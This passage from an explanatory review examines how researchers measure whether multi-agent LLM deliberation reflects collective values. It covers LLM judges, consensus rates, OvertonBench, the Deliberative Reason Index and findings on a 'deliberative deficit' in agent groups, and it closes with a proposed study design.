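No rule for combining budgets distinguishes real participants from fake ones. If the two extra supporters in the five-person group were fake accounts created by A, they would raise A's score from 60 to 76 under the average, from 55 to 80 under independent markets, and from 55 to 100 under the highest-total rule. In this example, the average is the easiest rule to exploit by exaggerating but the least sensitive to fake participants, so an organiser who adopts a truthful rule has even more reason to check that every agent represents one real person.

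## How can one tell whether an outcome reflects collective values?

Even with honest rules, real participants and equally capable agents, a group can end up with a budget that few of its members would accept. Detecting this requires a measure of success. Researchers can count correct answers on factual questions, but on questions about values they rely on substitutes, such as a judge's verdict or the speed of agreement. Most of these can improve while the outcome becomes less representative.

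### Judges and agreement

The cheapest method is to have an LLM judge compare two outputs and count how often each one wins. The win rate measures only that judge's preferences under its instructions. The weak correlation between the two judges in the negotiation-training study suggests that another judge may disagree. Models can also overrate their own outputs. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol gave its own debating agents 2.75 out of 3 for justifying their claims, while judges from other companies gave them 1.95.

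Another common measure is whether the agents agree, and how quickly. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared both measures with human judgment. It collected debates on city planning and politics between agents running on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three people read each pair of transcripts and chose the one with the better deliberation. The table shows how often each measure favoured the same transcript as most of the readers (chance is 50%). The ranges cover the three models and mixed teams.

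| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 50–55% | 49–52% |
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| LLM judge | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Average of four process metrics | 72–75% | 70–74% |

The process metrics give higher scores when agents change position for good reasons, move closer to one another, share influence evenly and converge gradually. Part of their lead comes from the readers' instructions, which told readers to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence. With only 60 pairs per subject, each figure could also easily be off by six points. But consensus did little better than chance, which is a good reason not to use it as a sign of quality.

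The process metrics are also flawed when agents speak for real people. Engagement multiplies the size of each change in position by a judge's rating of the reasons for it, so a delegate that faithfully keeps its user's view for five rounds scores zero. Responsiveness counts moves towards the rest of the group, including those caused by conformity. When Pitre and colleagues told agents to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64% but responsiveness by only 31%.

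### Scores based on people's preferences

Similarity scores at least start from what particular people asked for, and they can show whether an agent moved the outcome towards its user's request. But the mean score is a poor measure of collective values because it favours majorities. In the group of five where three people share A's view, the average budget has a mean score of 66.4, while the budget that gives A's side everything it asked for has a mean of 76. A researcher who reported only the mean would conclude that the second budget represented the group better. Reporting the lowest score as well (52 for the first budget and 40 for the second) would show that the second budget serves the minority worse.

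Satisfaction ratings can reflect things that the stated budgets leave out, including what people learned along the way. They can also mislead, because people may not know what they could have had. In Anthropic's market experiment, people whose agents got worse prices rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did.

Anthis and colleagues note that research on organisations distinguishes procedural justice, the perceived fairness of a procedure, from the fairness of its result. For example, someone can lose a fair vote or benefit from a rigged one. High procedural justice scores are therefore evidence that people would accept a process, but not that its decisions match their values.

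Some studies ask the agents, instead of people, how well an outcome represents them. In the Swiss experiments by Gudiño-Rosero, a mediator proposes several statements in each of five rounds, and agents modelled on lawmakers judge how well each statement represents them. The system converts these judgments into ratings from 1 to 5 and adopts the statement with the highest average. The experiments use the same ratings to measure whether representation improved. This shows whether the mediator can satisfy the agents, but the lawmakers don't rate the statements.

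Agents may be satisfied with an outcome only because they are similar. In the political debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, teams whose agents all used the same model scored 0.56 on a measure of how much their satisfaction rose, while mixed teams scored 0.35. Agents in the mixed teams converged more gradually and responded slightly more to one another.

### How well the agents talk

The Discourse Quality Index, which researchers used to score human discussions in the chatbot experiment, can identify discussions that are rude or poorly argued. But Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *Benchmarking Deliberative Quality across Sites* that researchers have no agreed threshold for high or low quality, so a score means little without a comparison.

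Jang and colleagues scored ordinary discussions between GPT-6-sol agents, in which 47% of agents changed sides, and discussions in which no agent did.

| | Agents changed sides | No agent changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Reciprocity measures whether a message responds to other people's points. The discussions that changed nobody's mind scored higher on every measure except appeals to the common good. Even monologues, in which agents could not read one another's messages, scored at least as high as real discussions on the first three measures. A discussion can therefore score well on discourse quality without having any effect.

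### Coverage of viewpoints

Coverage measures test whether a text includes the views people hold. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench from a study with 1,208 participants. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), it has 60 questions and groups the people who answered each one into clusters with similar opinions. Each person rates from 1 to 5 how well a response represents their view, and a cluster counts as covered if its average rating is at least 4. A response that averages 4.5, 4.2, 4.0, 3.6 and 2.1 across five clusters covers three of them and scores 60%.

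A judge model predicts the ratings so that new models can be scored without collecting more. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* changed the judge's instructions so that a response gets credit for including a person's view among others, even if the response as a whole doesn't side with that person. This makes sense for an overview of a debate, but scores from the original and changed instructions aren't comparable.

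Measures of coverage can detect omissions that measures of neutrality can miss. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench scores and political neutrality, so a cautious centrist answer may leave many people out. However, a model can look more pluralistic by listing more views, including ones that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking that people support the views listed and comparing automated judges with human ones, especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the automated judges.

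*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) also objects that OvertonBench scores can only rise as a response adds perspectives. But adding one group's view may make another group like the response less, and long responses are harder to read. The paper instead proposes measuring whether different groups approve of the response to a similar degree.

That alternative is better suited to a shared decision. A report on the three-person budget could explain C's reasons perfectly and then recommend the pact between A and B that gives C's priorities almost nothing. It would have full coverage, but C would be unlikely to approve.

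### The Deliberative Reason Index

Unlike these measures, the Deliberative Reason Index tests for meta-consensus, a group's shared understanding of its disagreement. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate it. Before and after a discussion, each participant privately rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranks a shorter list of policies.

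One case was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The considerations included whether erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and whether the road mattered for tourism. The policies ranged from paving the road to closing it.

For every pair of participants, researchers calculate two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the policies. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 means that they put everything in opposite orders. If the group reasons consistently, two people who see the considerations alike should also rank the policies alike, and people who see them differently should differ about the policies to a similar degree. The index measures how far the pairs depart from this pattern. Flechtner gives the formula as:

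index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between a pair's two correlations

Suppose A, B and C discuss the road.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B and C | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The average gap is 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. B and C barely lower the index, because they disagree about the road policies about as much as they disagree about the considerations. A and C have the largest gap, because their policy preferences are more similar than their views of the considerations.

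Flechtner states that the index runs from −1 to 1, but the printed formula can give lower values. Two people who rate every consideration identically but rank the policies in opposite orders have correlations of 1 and −1. The gap between these correlations is 2, which gives an index of −3. The stated range holds only if the average gap is at most 1.

Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point, with one correlation on each axis, and measure its perpendicular distance from the line where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by the square root of 2, so it ranks pairs in the same order. They treat strongly negative scores as a hypothetical extreme, so the error in the stated range probably matters little in practice. The choice of formula matters more. The *deliberr* software manual (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) gives both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, so researchers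 who compare scores across studies need to check which one each study used.

### What the index shows about people

The Bloomfield Track jury scored −0.07 on the index before its discussions and 0.49 afterwards. Its members had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from both sides of the public debate had polarised their views on the road itself. The index rose in 16 of 19 forums. In an Uppsala experiment, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

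Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss cases and found a large average gain of 0.89 standard deviations. Gains tended to be weaker, or even negative, in forums that ended with a vote or strongly influenced policy. If voting causes this, perhaps by encouraging people to campaign for their favourite option, then adding a fixed voting rule to a discussion would reduce the gain. But with only 22 forums that differed in many ways, the study can't establish the cause.

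The index is useful because agreement on a policy doesn't raise the score by itself. If people give in on the policies but keep their different views of the considerations, their agreement on the two no longer matches, and the score falls. But if they adopt someone else's whole outlook, the score can rise. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because participants answered in private and many who still disagreed had become more consistent.

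Identical answers are a serious concern with language models. If five agents give the same answers, their correlations are all 1, so every gap is zero and the index is 1 before deliberation begins. A useful evaluation therefore also has to measure diversity. Flechtner treats each member's answers as a point in space and takes the average distance between pairs, which is zero for identical agents.

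### The deliberative deficit

*The Deliberative Deficit* applies all of this to groups of five agents. Flechtner analysed 1,980 runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, with 11 configurations of models that included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the configurations mixed models from different companies. In a third of the runs, agents repeated the survey without any discussion, to show how much answers changed without it. In the rest, agents talked for two rounds, with either a brief instruction to deliberate or a longer one that asked them to give reasons, engage with others and avoid premature consensus.

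| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The agents' figures for the index and diversity come from the runs with longer instructions. The human discourse score comes from a deliberative poll called Europolis, and the other human figures come from 407 members of the 12 assemblies.

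The agents talked roughly as well as people did but gained less than a third as much on the index. With the brief instruction, the gain was not clearly different from zero. Even with the longer one, it varied widely by topic, from a high of about 0.24 on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, to negative values on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents do better on practical questions than on contested ones, where deliberation matters most, but acknowledges that results for individual topics are only suggestive.

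The low diversity is the strongest of these findings. The design explains some of it, since most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and minimal randomness. But the groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5, half the human figure.

Flechtner also emphasises that people's answers moved closer together while the agents' moved slightly apart. This is weaker evidence of a difference in reasoning, because agents that start out nearly identical have little room to converge. The comparison of gains has a similar weakness, since Flechtner suggests that the agents may already have shared a meta-consensus from their training, which would have left them less to gain. The agents' two rounds of text were also a much more limited exercise than a citizens' assembly, which usually provides balanced information and a facilitator.

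### Adding diversity with personas

Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions, on three topics and with two models, to test whether more varied agents would deliberate more like people. Software sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their views of the considerations. A language model then described each cluster's outlook, and each group of five agents received all five descriptions.

Diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve (its change of −0.058 was not statistically significant). Among people, agreement had risen more on the policies (by 0.104) than on the considerations (by 0.077). Among the agents, it rose by 0.066 on the considerations and did not change on the policies. Flechtner suggests that the agents were adjusting their reasons to fit their preferences.

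A simpler explanation lies in the instructions. The descriptions also had to include which policies the persona would support or oppose, and the agents were told to adopt the viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the survey. Agents that follow such instructions will rarely change their policy rankings. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, one line restating an agent's position prevented most changes of side.

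The groups also differed from the assemblies. On the energy topic, the clusters had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, so three of the five agents together represented only five of the 29 people. The pilot shows that varied personas are not enough to produce human-like deliberation, at least with these instructions, but not how delegates with briefings from real people would behave.

### DelibSim and other benchmarks

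*Can LLMs deliberate?* presents the same kind of evaluation as DelibSim, an open simulation environment that other researchers can use with their own models and prompts. It reports the same number of runs and the same results, so it doesn't independently confirm the deliberative deficit.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes another recent benchmark, PluralEval, which breaks real crowd discussions into individual opinions, groups similar opinions together, and has a model judge which of these groups a response expresses.

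| Benchmark | What it scores | Human evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| DelibSim | How agents talk, and whether their preferences fit their reasons | Data from a deliberative poll and 12 citizens' assemblies |
| Pitre and colleagues' metrics | How positions and influence change during a debate | Readers' choices between transcripts |
| OvertonBench | Which viewpoints a response represents | People's ratings of responses |
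| PluralEval | Which opinions a response expresses | Crowd discussions |

A system could do well on all four without anyone asking the people it represents whether they accept its decision. The index is calculated from the agents' answers, so a high score shows that the agents are consistent with one another, but not that they represent people faithfully. Giving the same survey to the people before and after they read the agents' discussion would show whether the discussion had helped them understand their disagreement.

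### If people endorse the result

Someone who cares mainly about outcomes could object that it doesn't matter whether agents deliberate as people do. Suppose A, B and C read the arguments, look at several possible budgets and all prefer the one their agents reached. It would be strange to reject that budget because the agents scored low on the index. Flechtner accepts that the critique depends on deliberative democrats' view of democracy, and that people who see democracy as combining preferences would worry more about whether the system distorts those preferences.

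A deliberative democrat can reply that endorsement is easy to get for the wrong reasons. Flechtner makes this complaint about the Habermas Machine, whose users may have approved of statements because of their agreeable wording. People may also endorse a budget because they don't know a better one was available.

But these are reasons to measure endorsement more carefully, with concrete decisions, good information and real alternatives. They don't show that agents must reason like a citizens' assembly. The objection therefore succeeds against requiring every system to pass a test based on the index. The deficit still matters if an organisation presents the agents' conclusion as what the public would have decided after deliberating, because that is a claim about how people reason.

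### A fair comparison

A study of whether groups of agents do better than a single model should use groups made up entirely of real people, and topics on which those people disagree. Five people would each give one interview and state a preferred budget. The same model would then produce budgets in several ways:

- Five delegates discuss the interviews, and a writer drafts the budget.
- Five delegates each write the same number of messages without seeing the others', and the same writer drafts the budget from those.
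- A single model reads all five interviews, then drafts and revises the budget alone.
- A published rule, such as the average or independent markets, combines the five stated budgets.

The first three methods should use the same number of tokens. The second method, the sealed monologue that Jang and colleagues used, separates the effect of having five agents from the effect of letting them talk.

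All five people would then read a balanced briefing that includes the main arguments from every method, and state their preferred budget again. After that, they would see the resulting budgets in random order, without being told which method produced each one, and say which they could accept and which they prefer. The source is hidden because people may like the idea of having an advocate regardless of what it achieves. Researchers would ask separately how satisfied people were with the process.

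The main result should be how acceptable each budget is to the least satisfied member of the group, reported alongside the average. Comparing each budget with people's second budgets would provide a check that doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale. Repeating each method several times, with the speaking order shuffled, would show how much of any difference between methods is due to chance.

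The five people in a group judge the same budgets, so the number of groups matters more than the number of people. If every group sees all the budgets, about 130 groups would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between two methods equal to a quarter of the standard deviation of that difference across groups. That would take about 650 people, fewer than the 746 in the Google DeepMind experiment, but it would be harder to organise because all five members of each group have to take part.
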